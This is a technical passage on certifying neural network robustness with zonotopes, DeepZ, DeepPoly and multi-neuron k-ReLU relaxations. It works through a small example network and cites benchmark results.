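Their tool, TwoSafe, proved global robustness for an activity-recognition network with 561 inputs and 500 ReLUs in 1.4 seconds, for ε = 0.001 and τ = 0.6. Verifying an aircraft collision avoidance network with 300 ReLUs, on a restricted part of its input space, took 182 seconds at τ = 0.99 and 6,742 seconds at τ = 0.7, and hit the two-hour limit at τ = 0.6. The earlier tool they compared against proved this property only for a network with seven hidden neurons. This is a large improvement, but the proved perturbations are small. On the activity network, whose inputs run from −1 to 1, TwoSafe could prove only the τ = 0.99 case when ε was raised to 0.01. That network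 was also trained with a penalty on large weights, which is known to make verification easier.

### Sets in a latent space

A generator network turns a short list of learned features, which is a point in its latent space, into an image. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) uses such a network to avoid curved sets. If the network is piecewise linear, and moving along a line in latent space rotates the image it produces, the images form a chain of straight segments. Each segment is a zonotope with one generator vector, just like the brightness change. On 100 MNIST images, the gap between each pixel's lower and upper bound was about 40% smaller on average than DeepG's. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the chain contains images produced by the generator network, and a proof about them applies to true rotations only if the network reproduces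 those rotations faithfully.

An encoder works in the opposite direction, mapping raw data to features. Wu and colleagues simulated a quadrotor that carries a hanging load through a gate. The quadrotor's state has 16 dimensions, and measurement errors make it uncertain by up to 0.05 in position and velocity and 0.02 in the angles and their rates, so the set of possible states is a box. The encoder turns this box into a zonotope of 8 features that vary together. A controller then uses the range formula to check linear safety conditions at the worst point of the zonotope. The whole control step takes 0.92 milliseconds.

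In five test scenarios, the controller got through the gate every time. A version that checked only the centre of the zonotope succeeded once, and one that subtracted a fixed safety margin succeeded twice. In 135 of 3,324 checks, the centre looked safe but the worst point of the zonotope didn't. Some of these may have been false alarms, since the zonotope also contains states that can't occur. The gap between centre and worst point was on average 12 times as large for the vertical clearance condition as for the condition on the load's swing, which helps explain why a single fixed margin worked badly. Five scenarios are little evidence, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the learned model of the quadrotor's motion is too inaccurate for the formal guarantee to hold for the physical system.

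### Round balls and pointed ones

Two common perturbation sets aren't zonotopes. The L2 ball, which limits the sum of the squared pixel changes to r², is curved, whereas a zonotope has flat faces. The L1 ball limits the sum of the absolute changes to r. In two dimensions it's a diamond, which is a zonotope, but in three it's an octahedron, which isn't, because its faces are triangles and every face of a zonotope is centrally symmetric. The L1 ball also has triangular faces in every higher dimension.

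We can still enclose these sets in zonotopes. In the plane, a regular polygon with 2p sides is a zonotope with p generators. If we draw it around a circle, its corners stick out by 41% of the radius for p = 2, 8% for p = 4 and 2% for p = 8. With 784 pixels, the obvious enclosure is the box with half-width r. If all weights of a linear score have the same size, this box overestimates the possible change in the score by a factor of 28 for the L2 ball and 784 for the L1 ball.

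Multi-norm zonotopes avoid the enclosure. They have two groups of symbols,

x = c + A·φ + B·e,

where each entry of e lies in [−1, 1] as usual, and the entries of φ share a budget: their Lp norm is at most 1. (The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares, and the L1 norm is the sum of absolute values.) An L2 ball of radius r is then simply x = c + r·φ with p = 2. Affine layers remain exact, because they multiply A and B by the weight matrix in the same way. Only the range formula changes. If a and b are the rows of A and B for one variable with centre value c0, its range is

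c0 ± (‖a‖_q + ‖b‖_1), with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For p = 2, q is also 2, so the coefficients in a contribute the square root of the sum of their squares. For p = 1, they contribute only their largest absolute value.

If the inputs of the small network fill a disc of radius 1 instead of a square, x3 = φ1 + φ2 has the range ±√2. If they fill an L1 ball of radius 1, the range is ±1. The box gives ±2 in both cases. As with the brightness change, the shared budget tightens the ranges from the first layer on. Errors from later ReLUs can enter as ordinary symbols in e, so the rest of the analysis changes little.

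### Giving ERAN a zonotope

ERAN can read a zonotope directly from a text file. The file starts with two whole numbers, the number of input dimensions D and the number of terms per dimension N. Then come D·N coefficients. Term 0 of each dimension is the centre, so N is one more than the number of noise symbols. For the small network, with x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, the file contains

2 3
0 1 0
0 0 1

The brightness change for MNIST needs the header "784 2" followed by two coefficients for each pixel, its original value and 0.1, or 1,568 in total. An L∞ ball in the same format would need 615,440 coefficients.

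According to ERAN's documentation, this option works only with DeepZ and RefineZono, which refines DeepZ with linear programming and MILP solvers. It therefore can't be combined with RefinePoly, which bounds ReLUs in groups and is the analysis the documentation recommends for precise incomplete verification.

A certifier restricted to box inputs can still handle a zonotope, because a zonotope is the image of the box [−1, 1]^p under the map e ↦ c + G·e. We can put this map in front of the network as an extra affine layer and certify the enlarged network on the box. Cohen and colleagues do something similar for rotations, with a special first layer that contains their pixel bounds. The extra layer helps only if the certifier tracks the relations between neurons, as DeepPoly does. Plain box analysis would lose these relations immediately after that layer.

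## How does a zonotope pass through a ReLU, and what does it lose?

Affine layers map a zonotope to another zonotope without error. Stable ReLUs do too, since they either leave an affine form unchanged or replace it with 0. An unstable ReLU is not linear over its input range, so an affine form can't represent its output exactly. The certifier therefore approximates max(0, x) by a straight line and adds a new noise symbol to cover the difference. The standard rule comes from DeepZ, the 2018 certifier of Singh and colleagues.

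### Two parallel lines around the graph

Suppose a pre-activation x ranges over [l, u], with l < 0 < u, and let y = ReLU(x). DeepZ represents y as λ·x plus a constant plus a multiple of a new symbol that ranges over [−1, 1]. This bounds y between two parallel lines of slope λ, so the pairs (x, y) fill a parallelogram with vertical sides at x = l and x = u. For soundness, the parallelogram must contain the graph of the ReLU, which is flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u).

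For any slope between 0 and 1, the line y = λ·x touches the graph at 0 and lies on or below it everywhere else, so it can serve as the lower side. The upper side only has to clear the two end points (l, 0) and (u, u), because the rest of the graph lies below the straight line between them. The slope determines which end point matters:

- If λ ≤ u/(u − l), the upper side passes through (u, u). It is y = λ·x + (1 − λ)·u, and the area is (1 − λ)·u·(u − l).
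- If λ ≥ u/(u − l), the upper side passes through (l, 0). It is y = λ·(x − l), and the area is λ·(−l)·(u − l).

The first area shrinks as λ grows and the second increases, so the smallest parallelogram has λ = u/(u − l), with an upper side through both end points. Its height at every x is −u·l/(u − l). Writing μ for half of this height,

μ = −u·l/(2(u − l)),

we get DeepZ's rule for an unstable ReLU:

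y = λ·x + μ + μ·e_new.

The term λ·x multiplies every coefficient of x by λ, so the output keeps a weakened relation to the inputs and to all the other neurons. The new symbol belongs to this neuron alone.

Putting λ = u/(u − l) into either formula gives an area of −l·u for DeepZ's parallelogram. The smallest convex set around the graph is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its base has length −l and its height is u, so its area is −l·u/2, half that of the parallelogram.

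Singh and colleagues didn't use this triangle, though an earlier verifier had, because zonotopes are centrally symmetric and triangles are not. To use the triangle, a certifier has to add inequalities to its affine forms or give them up, and either way it loses the simple range formula.

### The range [−2, 5]

In the small network, both pre-activations have l = −2 and u = 2, so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.5. With e3 and e4 as the new symbols,

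x5 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 + 0.5·e3,
x6 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2 + 0.5·e4,
x7 = x5 + 2·x6 = 1.5 + 1.5·e1 − 0.5·e2 + 0.5·e3 + e4.

The absolute values of the symbols' coefficients add up to 3.5, so DeepZ bounds x7 within [−2, 5]. The true range is [0, 4], and the box gives [0, 6]. DeepZ's upper bound is better than the box's but still too high to prove x7 ≤ 4.

The symbols also show where the error comes from. The bound of 5 is reached only when e1 = 1 and e2 = −1, the input where the real network reaches 4. At that input x3 = 0, so the real x5 is 0, but the parallelogram allows any value up to 2μ = 1. The other ReLU adds no error there because x4 = 2 is an end point of its range, where the upper line touches the ReLU's graph.

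The lower bound of −2 is worse than the box's 0 because the lower side of the parallelogram is below zero wherever x is negative, even though a ReLU never outputs a negative number. In general, DeepZ gives y the range [λ·l, u]. Here x5 and x6 each get [−1, 2], while the box gives them the exact range [0, 2]. Neither method is always more precise, though, because the box contains the impossible point x5 = x6 = 2, which the zonotope excludes by limiting x5 + x6 to at most 3.

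Since both methods are sound, the true value lies in the intersection of their ranges, here [0, 5]. Running both makes sense because box analysis takes very little computation compared with zonotope analysis. Lemesle and colleagues describe combining domains as one way to improve an analysis that is too imprecise, and their verifier PyRAT does this. Intersecting at every layer helps more than intersecting once at the end. For example, if the small network had another ReLU after x7, the range [−2, 5] would make that ReLU unstable and require a new symbol with coefficient 5/7. With [0, 5] it would be stable, and x7 would pass through unchanged.

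### Is the smallest area the best choice?

DeepZ minimises the area for each ReLU separately, without looking at how later layers use the output. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it doesn't always give the tightest final bounds. In the small network, suppose we keep λ = 0.5 for x5 and use λ = 0.25 for x6. The parallelogram for x6 then has area 6 instead of 4, and

x6 = 0.75 + 0.25·e1 − 0.25·e2 + 0.75·e4,
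x7 = 2 + e1 + 0.5·e3 + 1.5·e4.

The range is now [−1, 5], which is strictly better than DeepZ's. The terms in e2 cancel, and this outweighs the larger error term.

The upper bound stays at 5, however, and no other pair of slopes can lower it. For slopes λ5 and λ6 the upper bound works out as

2·max(λ5, 1 − λ5) + 4·max(λ6, 1 − λ6) + 2·max(λ5, 2·λ6).

The first term is at least 1, and the other two together are at least 4·(1 − λ6) + 4·λ6 = 4, so the sum is at least 5. Even the triangle relaxation gives 5 when applied to each ReLU separately, so the remaining error comes from treating the two ReLUs one at a time.

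Singh and colleagues considered minimising the volume of the whole output zonotope instead, but rejected this because it would take too much computation. DeepZ's rule is also easy to run in parallel because it handles each neuron separately, which a certifier could not do if it minimised the volume of the whole zonotope.

### One new symbol per unstable ReLU

For one neuron with p noise symbols, the rule computes l and u, multiplies the coefficients by λ and appends one more, so it takes time linear in p. The next affine layer takes more computation because it multiplies its weight matrix by every generator, including the new ones. An MNIST network with six hidden layers of 500 ReLUs starts with 784 symbols and could end with 3,784.

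A larger ε makes the analysis slower because it widens the ranges of the pre-activations, so more of them include 0, and each of those adds a symbol. On a convolutional network that Singh and colleagues call ConvBig, the average time per image rose from 5 seconds at ε = 0.1 to 7 at ε = 0.2 and 17 at ε = 0.3. DeepZ's running time hardly changes with ε on networks with sigmoid or tanh activations, because these functions are curved everywhere and DeepZ adds a symbol for practically every neuron whatever ε is.

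Order reduction limits the number of symbols. After a layer with n neurons, the certifier can keep k of the old generators and replace the others with a box that encloses them, as in Girard's method. This box needs at most n generators, one along each neuron's axis. Each new ReLU symbol affects only one neuron so far, so its generator also lies along an axis and can be merged with the box's generator there without adding any points. Each layer then passes on at most k + n symbols, however deep the network is.

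The loss depends on which generators the certifier keeps. After its ReLUs, the small network has four generators for (x5, x6): (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, −0.5), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). Boxing the first and merging it with the last two leaves (0.5, −0.5), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and x7 still lies in [−2, 5]. Boxing the second instead widens the range to [−3, 6]. Since x7 weights x5 by 1 and x6 by 2, the two entries of (0.5, −0.5) contribute 0.5 and −1, which partly cancel only while they share a generator.

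### The older rule in AI2

DeepZ replaced the more general method of AI2, the analyser of Gehr and colleagues, which treats a ReLU as a program with two branches. AI2 cuts the zonotope into a part with x ≥ 0 and a part with x < 0, sets x to 0 in the second part, and joins the results into one zonotope that contains both. It then repeats this for the layer's next ReLU. The cut loses precision because the pieces are usually not zonotopes, so AI2 encloses each of them in one, for example by narrowing the intervals of the noise symbols. The join also loses precision, because it adds further points.

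Worked by hand on the small network, this method does better than DeepZ. The condition x3 ≥ 0 means e1 + e2 ≥ 0, which doesn't narrow the interval of either symbol, so the first piece is the whole diamond |x3| + |x4| ≤ 2. The second piece is the line segment where the first coordinate is 0, which the diamond already contains. The join is therefore the same diamond, and the second ReLU leaves it unchanged in the same way. The diamond contains the true triangle of values for (x5, x6), and x5 + 2·x6 ranges over [−4, 4] on it, which proves x7 ≤ 4. The better result is luck and not a general advantage, since x5 now has the range [−2, 2], the same range x3 had before the ReLU.

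On real networks, Singh and colleagues found AI2 significantly less precise than DeepZ and also slower, which they attribute to its computationally demanding join. AI2 can postpone the loss of precision by keeping up to N zonotopes separate. When there are more than N, it joins two whose bounding boxes have nearby centres. Gehr and colleagues report that this proves stronger properties than using a single zonotope, but AI2 must pass each additional zonotope through the rest of the network.

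DeepZ also accounts for rounding errors more carefully than many fast certifiers of its time. For instance, if l = −1 and u = 2, λ is 2/3, which a computer can't store exactly in binary. DeepZ therefore stores an interval, rounded outwards, for every coefficient and for λ and μ. It also adds small error terms because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions.

### What DeepZ could certify in 2018

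Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ on the first 100 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a limit of ten minutes per run. On a fully connected MNIST network with 610 hidden units and ε up to 0.03, DeepZ was as precise as Fast-Lin, a competing certifier, and up to 2.5 times as fast. The precision was equal because both bound each unstable ReLU by the same two parallel lines. However, Fast-Lin handled only fully connected ReLU networks and didn't protect against rounding errors.

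The largest network was a convolutional MNIST network with 88,500 hidden units. DeepZ verified 97% of the robustness properties on it at ε = 0.1, in 133 seconds per image on average, and 95% on a residual network with 71,650 units, in 29 seconds. Both networks were easier to verify than ordinary ones because they had been trained with DiffAI, which uses abstract interpretation during training. Precision also fell quickly as the radius grew. On ConvBig, DeepZ verified 97% of the properties at ε = 0.1, 79% at ε = 0.2 and 37% at ε = 0.3.

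We can't tell from these numbers alone how much of the drop is due to DeepZ, because the images it failed on may have had adversarial examples. Another reviewer suggested running an attack to find out. ETH Zurich's later results for a network with the same name, on 1,000 images, suggest that most of the failures at ε = 0.3 were false alarms. The attack showed that at most 80.4% of those images could be robust, and an analysis that bounds ReLUs in groups certified 77.5%.

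### DeepPoly drops the symmetry

A year later, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, presented DeepPoly, which gives up zonotopes. It stores one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound for each neuron, written in terms of earlier neurons, together with an interval. For an unstable ReLU, the upper bound is the same line as DeepZ's,

y ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l).

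DeepPoly uses either y ≥ 0 or y ≥ x as the lower bound, whichever gives the smaller triangle. The triangle's area is u·(u − l)/2 for y ≥ 0 and −l·(u − l)/2 for y ≥ x. The smaller area is never larger than that of DeepZ's parallelogram, and the two are equal only when u = −l. The best possible triangle needs both lower bounds, but keeping both would make the number of bounds grow exponentially as the analysis goes through the layers.

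DeepPoly gets its intervals by back-substitution. It starts from a neuron's bound and replaces each earlier neuron by that neuron's own bound, using upper or lower bounds according to the sign of the coefficient, until only inputs remain. On the small network this gives

x7 = x5 + 2·x6 ≤ (0.5·x3 + 1) + 2·(0.5·x4 + 1) = 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 3 ≤ 5.

Both areas are equal here, and in that case DeepPoly chooses y ≥ 0, so the lower bound on x7 is 0. The range of x7 is then [0, 5], the same as the intersection of the box and DeepZ ranges, so the proof of x7 ≤ 4 still fails.

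ETH Zurich's software page for ERAN, *ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks*, compares the two methods on networks trained with DiffAI. Its table gives the percentage of robustness properties verified and the average time per image.

| Network | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvBig | 0.1 | 97% in 5 s | 97% in 50 s |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 0.2 | 79% in 7 s | 78% in 61 s |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 0.3 | 37% in 17 s | 43% in 88 s |
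| MNIST, ConvSuper (88,500 units) | 0.1 | 97% in 133 s | 97% in 400 s |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 0.006 | 50% in 39 s | 52% in 322 s |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 0.008 | 33% in 46 s | 40% in 331 s |

DeepPoly took 3 to 10 times as long on these convolutional networks, and its advantage is clear only at the larger radii, where many ReLUs are unstable. At ε = 0.2 on MNIST it was one point behind, which could be a single image, since only about 100 were tested. Singh and colleagues say that DeepPoly was always more precise on their benchmarks, but the method doesn't guarantee this, because a smaller triangle doesn't have to lie inside the parallelogram. For positive x, for example, the bound y ≥ 0 is weaker than DeepZ's y ≥ λ·x.

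DeepPoly's extra computation comes from back-substitution. For a network with L layers of at most n neurons, computing one neuron's interval takes time proportional to n²·L, and DeepPoly repeats this for every neuron, whereas DeepZ only propagates forward through the network. On the fully connected MNIST network with 610 hidden units, DeepPoly was still both the fastest and the most precise of the tools.

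All of these times come from CPU runs in 2018 and 2019. ETH Zurich has since released a GPU version of DeepPoly, so the speed ratios may be quite different today.

### The same rule in 2026

DeepZ's rule for ReLUs is still in use. Athavale and colleagues add one generator per unstable ReLU in their work on global robustness. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) uses the rule to bound how far the outputs of a quantised network can differ from those of the original. Engineers often quantise a network to run it on small devices, replacing its weights and neuron values with low-precision integers.

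Debbas and colleagues send one zonotope through each network and subtract the results. For the original network, they use DeepZ's λ and μ. In the quantised network, each neuron rounds its value to an integer and then clamps it to the allowed range. Handling these two steps separately would add two symbols per neuron, so they derive a combined rule that adds only one. Like DeepZ's rule, it encloses the function's graph, here a staircase with flat ends, between two parallel lines as close together as possible.

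The experiments used ten aircraft collision avoidance networks, with three levels of precision and five radii. Each network has 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs, so each zonotope has at most 305 symbols. The table shows the average width of the error bounds at the smallest and largest radius. The constrained zonotopes add the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x for every unstable ReLU, which cut the parallelogram down to the triangle. They also add similar limits for the quantised neurons. DRA-Sym is an earlier method that uses symbolic linear bounds.

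| Method | Width at ε ≈ 0.012 | Width at ε ≈ 0.102 | Average time, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| zonotopes | 2.3 | 1,108.4 | 0.002 s |
| constrained zonotopes | 1.4 | 705.6 | 0.382 s |
| DRA-Sym | 8.5 | 435.0 | 0.564 s |

Cutting off the extra corners made the bounds 36% narrower on average across all tests but took about 190 times as long, because the certifier then has to solve linear programs. Plain zonotopes were nearly 300 times as fast as DRA-Sym. Their bounds were tighter than DRA-Sym's at the smallest radius but 2.5 times as wide at the largest.

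Between the two columns, the radius ε also becomes about 9 times as large, while the zonotope bounds become about 480 times as wide. Some of this widening may be real, since the networks aren't linear, but much of it is probably approximation error that builds up over six layers. In another test by Debbas and colleagues, both networks shared their input symbols so that the effect of the input could cancel in the subtraction, but the average width barely changed, at 361.18 compared with 361.11. This suggests that most of the width in these averages, which the larger radii dominate, comes from the symbols that the approximations add.

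## What does bounding several ReLUs together add?

Box analysis, DeepZ and DeepPoly all fail to prove x7 ≤ 4 on the small network. All three enclose each ReLU in a separate shape, using only the interval of that ReLU's pre-activation. Even the best shape of this kind is too loose to prove the bound. The k-ReLU method encloses the inputs and outputs of several ReLUs in one joint shape. It gains precision only by using information about how the pre-activations vary together, which a zonotope can supply.

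### The best shape for a single ReLU

If all we know about a pre-activation x is that it lies in [l, u], with l < 0 < u, the smallest convex set around the ReLU's graph is the triangle

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l).

Ehlers proposed this relaxation in 2017. If a certifier can run for longer than DeepZ or DeepPoly, it can keep all three inequalities for every unstable ReLU, add the affine layers as equations, and use linear programming to find the largest output.

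Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that no method that bounds each ReLU separately over its interval, with a convex function from below and a concave function from above, can give a tighter output bound than this linear program. This is because the region between two such functions always contains the whole triangle. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

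The barrier also applies to dual methods, even though they never replace the ReLU by a larger shape. These methods drop the equation y = ReLU(x), add a weighted penalty for violating it, and look for the weights that give the best bound. Salman and colleagues proved that this best bound is the same as the triangle's. For any fixed weights, each ReLU contributes the minimum of a linear function over its graph, which equals the function's minimum over the graph's convex hull, the triangle.

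To see how much the barrier matters in practice, they solved the triangle programs exactly, including two per hidden neuron to find its interval. Their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. The table shows certified accuracy for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, converted from their reported error rates. The last column is the highest accuracy any certifier could reach, given the adversarial examples the MILP solver found.

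| Training | ε | Fast dual method | Triangles, solved exactly | MILP, one-hour limit | At most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.03 | 24% | 34% | 51% | 80% |
| on adversarial examples | 0.1 | 29% | 38% | 66% | 84% |
| on the dual method's own bounds | 0.1 | 82% | 83% | 86% | 86% |

On the first two networks, the exact solution certified about ten points more than the fast method but remained far below MILP. On the third, the fast method was already close to MILP. The barrier therefore matters most for networks trained without regard to certification.

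### Where the triangle goes wrong

On the small network, the linear program with triangles gives x7 ≤ 5. It includes x1 and x2 as variables, so it excludes impossible pairs such as x3 = x4 = 2. Its maximum is at the same input as DeepZ's, where x3 = 0 and x4 = 2. At that input, the triangles also allow x5 = 1 instead of 0.

The point (x3, x5) = (0, 1) is in the triangle because it lies halfway between (−2, 0) and (2, 2), which are both on the ReLU's graph. But whenever x3 is −2 or 2, x4 must be 0. The relaxation averages two situations in which x4 is 0 and uses the result where x4 is 2. This would be impossible if we averaged only over pairs (x3, x4) that can occur together, because (0, 2) is a corner of the diamond |x3| + |x4| ≤ 2 and so isn't an average of other points in the diamond.

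### Cutting a group into cases

Singh and colleagues proposed k-ReLU in 2019, in the paper that the small network comes from. Take k ReLUs in the same layer, with pre-activations z1, …, zk and outputs y1, …, yk. The method has four steps:

1. Find a polytope P that contains every combination of z1, …, zk that can occur.
2. Cut P by the sign of each pre-activation. This gives up to 2^k pieces.
3. Apply the ReLUs exactly on each piece. They are linear there, since each y is either equal to its z or 0.
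4. Take the convex hull K of all the resulting points (z1, …, zk, y1, …, yk).

Every real combination of inputs and outputs lies in one of the pieces, so K is sound. For a layer with n ReLUs, the certifier forms n/k groups, computes a hull for each, and uses

S ∩ K1 ∩ K2 ∩ … ∩ K(n/k),

where S is the convex set that it has already computed for the earlier neurons and the pre-activations. With k = 1, P is an interval and K is the triangle. With k = n and the tightest possible P, the result is the best convex relaxation of the whole layer given S, but it can take 2^n pieces to compute.

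### The proof of x7 ≤ 4

For the small network we take k = 2 and let P be the diamond. The signs of x3 and x4 cut it into four triangles, which meet at the origin. Their corners and the corresponding outputs are:

| (x3, x4) | (x5, x6) |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| (−2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, −2) | (0, 0) |

The hull of these five points in four dimensions is a simplex, the four-dimensional counterpart of a triangle, so exactly five inequalities describe it:

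x5 ≥ 0, x5 ≥ x3, x6 ≥ 0, x6 ≥ x4,
2·x5 + 2·x6 − x3 − x4 ≤ 2.

The triangles already contain the first four. The last is new, and there is a simple way to derive it. For any number x, 2·ReLU(x) − x = |x|, because the left-hand side is 2x − x = x if x is positive and 0 − x = −x if it is negative. Adding this identity for both neurons gives

2·x5 + 2·x6 − x3 − x4 = |x3| + |x4| ≤ 2.

The property follows in one line, using x5 ≥ 0 and x3 + x4 = 2·x1:

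x7 = x5 + 2·x6 ≤ 2·x5 + 2·x6 ≤ 2 + x3 + x4 = 2 + 2·x1 ≤ 4.

The triangles failed at x3 = 0, x4 = 2 and x6 = 2. There the new inequality becomes 2·x5 + 4 − 2 ≤ 2, which forces x5 down to its true value, 0. Over the diamond, the joint hull has one fifth the volume of the region the two triangles allow. Every corner of the hull is a point the real network reaches, so the bounds would be exact for any other output weights too.

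(Anyone who checks this against the original paper should know that its worked example has two slips. A caption gives the property as x9 ≤ 2 where the text proves x9 ≤ 4, with x9 equal to our x7. The text also lists the constraint x3 − x4 ≤ −2, which should have 2 on the right. As printed, it would leave only the inputs with x2 = −1.)

The gain can be much larger in a deep network, where errors build up from layer to layer. Singh and colleagues sent an L∞ ball with ε = 0.015 through an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons and measured the volume of the box around the outputs. The volume was 4.5 × 10^14 with triangles, 5.1 × 10^7 with pairs of ReLUs and 3.0 × 10^5 with groups of three. Since the box has ten dimensions, the average output interval was about 5 times narrower with pairs than with triangles, and about 8 times narrower with groups of three.

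Grouping isn't the only way past the barrier. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxes one ReLU at a time, but bounds it in terms of all the variables that enter the affine layer before it, instead of the pre-activation alone. On the small network, this gives x5 ≤ 1 + x2 and x6 ≤ 1 − x2. Together with x6 ≤ 2, they also prove the property:

x7 = x5 + x6 + x6 ≤ (1 + x2) + (1 − x2) + 2 = 4.

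The barrier therefore applies only to methods that relax each ReLU from the interval of its pre-activation. In this second proof, too, the triangle leaves out the fact that x3 and x4 depend on the same inputs.

### Why grouping gains nothing from a box

If the only constraints on x3 and x4 are that each lies in [−2, 2], then P is the square. The 2-ReLU hull is then the same as the two separate triangles, and the bound goes back to 5. The same happens for every k.

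The reason is that each output depends only on its own pre-activation. If the pre-activations range over a box, every pair (z1, y1) on the first ReLU's graph can occur with every pair (z2, y2) on the second's. The set of joint values is therefore the product of the two graphs, and the convex hull of a product is the product of the convex hulls. This is because if a is an average of points a_i with weights p_i, and b is an average of points b_j with weights q_j, then (a, b) is the average, with weights p_i·q_j, of the points (a_i, b_j), which all lie in the product. Salman and colleagues prove the general version, for any layer in which no two outputs share an input.

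Between the square and the diamond, the gain grows with the quality of the information. Suppose the certifier can prove |x3| + |x4| ≤ d for some d between 2 and 4. By the same identity as before, 2·x5 + 2·x6 − x3 − x4 ≤ d. Adding half of this to the triangle's bound x6 ≤ 0.5·x4 + 1 gives

x7 ≤ d/2 + 1 + 0.5·x3 + x4 = d/2 + 1 + 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 ≤ 3 + d/2.

This bound is 5 when d = 4 (the square) and 4 when d = 2 (the diamond). The hull gives no tighter bound, because it contains the point x3 = 0, x4 = 2, x5 = (d − 2)/2, x6 = 2, where x7 = 3 + d/2.

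### Reading the correlations off a zonotope

A zonotope can supply the missing inequalities directly, because the range formula gives the maximum of any weighted sum a1·z1 + … + ak·zk. This maximum is the sum's value at the centre plus the total of |a1·G_1j + … + ak·G_kj| over all noise symbols j, where G is the generator matrix. On the small network, the maximum is 2 for each of the coefficient pairs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the four resulting inequalities define the diamond.

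The certifier needs a set of sums to bound. kPoly, the verifier that Singh and colleagues built on k-ReLU, uses every combination of the coefficients −1, 0 and 1 except all zeros, which gives 3^k − 1 inequalities, or 8 for pairs and 26 for groups of three. Because a zonotope is symmetric, bounding one sum would give two of these inequalities, so 13 sums would be enough for three neurons.

These inequalities can miss a correlation. If z1 = e1 and z2 = 0.5·e1, the true set is a line segment, but all eight inequalities hold at (0, 0.5), which isn't on it. The coefficients (1, −2) would recover the segment, since z1 − 2·z2 is always 0. Singh and colleagues found that coefficients of −1, 0 and 1 gave the most precise results in their experiments. In *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*, Roth (2021) calls it an open problem whether a given number of inequalities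 has a theoretically optimal arrangement.

Grouping could gain even more precision on perturbation sets where pixels vary together. Suppose two neurons in the first layer always have the same pre-activation, z1 = z2 = e1. The triangles allow y1 − y2 to reach 0.5, at e1 = 0, while the joint hull keeps y1 = y2. On an L∞ ball, two neurons always have the same pre-activation only if their weights and biases are identical. When only the brightness changes, they need only have the same pre-activation on the original image and the same sum of weights.

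A brightness change also produces fewer cases. As long as no pixel reaches black or white, all pre-activations in the first layer move along a line that crosses each sign boundary at most once, so a group of k ReLUs in that layer has at most k + 1 cases instead of 2^k.

### Carrying the result forward

The hull K isn't centrally symmetric, so the zonotope can't absorb it without losing precision. But the certifier can express the new inequality in noise symbols and keep it alongside the affine forms. If we substitute DeepZ's forms for x5 and x6 into 2·x5 + 2·x6 − x3 − x4 ≤ 2, nearly everything cancels, and what remains is

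e3 + e4 ≤ 0.

Here e3 = 1 means that x5 is on the upper side of its parallelogram, and e4 = 1 means the same for x6. The inequality thus rules out both ReLUs being at their upper sides at once. DeepZ's form for the output was

x7 = 1.5 + 1.5·e1 − 0.5·e2 + 0.5·e3 + e4.

Since 0.5·(e3 + e4) is never positive, subtracting it can only increase the right-hand side:

x7 ≤ 1.5 + 1.5·e1 − 0.5·e2 + 0.5·e4 ≤ 4.

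This is a constrained zonotope, which the PyRAT verifier uses when it splits into cases. The multiplier here is 0.5. One extra inequality tightens DeepZ's bound of 5 to the exact value of 4, and no linear program is needed here.

Bounding several ReLUs together also improves the correlations for the next layer. DeepZ and DeepPoly both bound x5 + x6 by 3, although it never exceeds 2. With the constraint e3 + e4 ≤ 0, the affine form x5 + x6 = 1 + e1 + 0.5·(e3 + e4) is at most 2. If x5 and x6 fed another layer of ReLUs, bounding those ReLUs together would start from a tighter P.

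### When is a group sure to help?

Singh and colleagues state a theorem that, for k > 1, the k-ReLU relaxation is strictly smaller than the triangle relaxation if at least one group of neurons has a polytope P strictly smaller than the box formed by those neurons' intervals.

The condition makes sense, since bounding the ReLUs together gains nothing when P is the whole box, but it isn't quite sufficient. The proof shows that the group's hull K is strictly smaller than the product of the triangles, which is always true when P is smaller than the box, because K excludes every pre-activation that P excludes. But the relaxation is the intersection of K with S, and S may already exclude those pre-activations.

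In the earlier example of two equal neurons, with z1 = z2 anywhere in [−1, 1], S might contain this equation while the certifier computes P from the looser bound z1 − z2 ≤ 1.9. This bound cuts a small corner off the square near (1, −1), so the theorem's condition holds, but the final relaxation is the same as with triangles. For example, the triangles allow y1 = 0.5 and y2 = 0 at z1 = z2 = 0. This is the average of the exact ReLU outputs at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Both points satisfy z1 − z2 ≤ 1.9, so the joint relaxation allows it too. The bound on y1 − y2 starts to improve only when the certifier can prove z1 − z2 ≤ d for some d below 1.

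The practical claim still holds despite this exception, and Singh and colleagues write only that k-ReLU is "typically strictly more precise". But a correlation has to be tight enough to affect pre-activations that can actually occur. A bound that only cuts off part of the box may add computing time without improving precision.

### Where kPoly gets its correlations

Singh and colleagues built kPoly on DeepPoly, not on zonotopes. To bound a sum such as x3 + x4, kPoly uses DeepPoly's back-substitution, which here gives 2·x1 ≤ 2, the same bound as the zonotope. When the inputs range over a box, back-substitution and zonotopes always agree on sums of first-layer pre-activations, because these sums are affine functions of the inputs. They can differ in later layers because DeepZ and DeepPoly relax the ReLUs differently.

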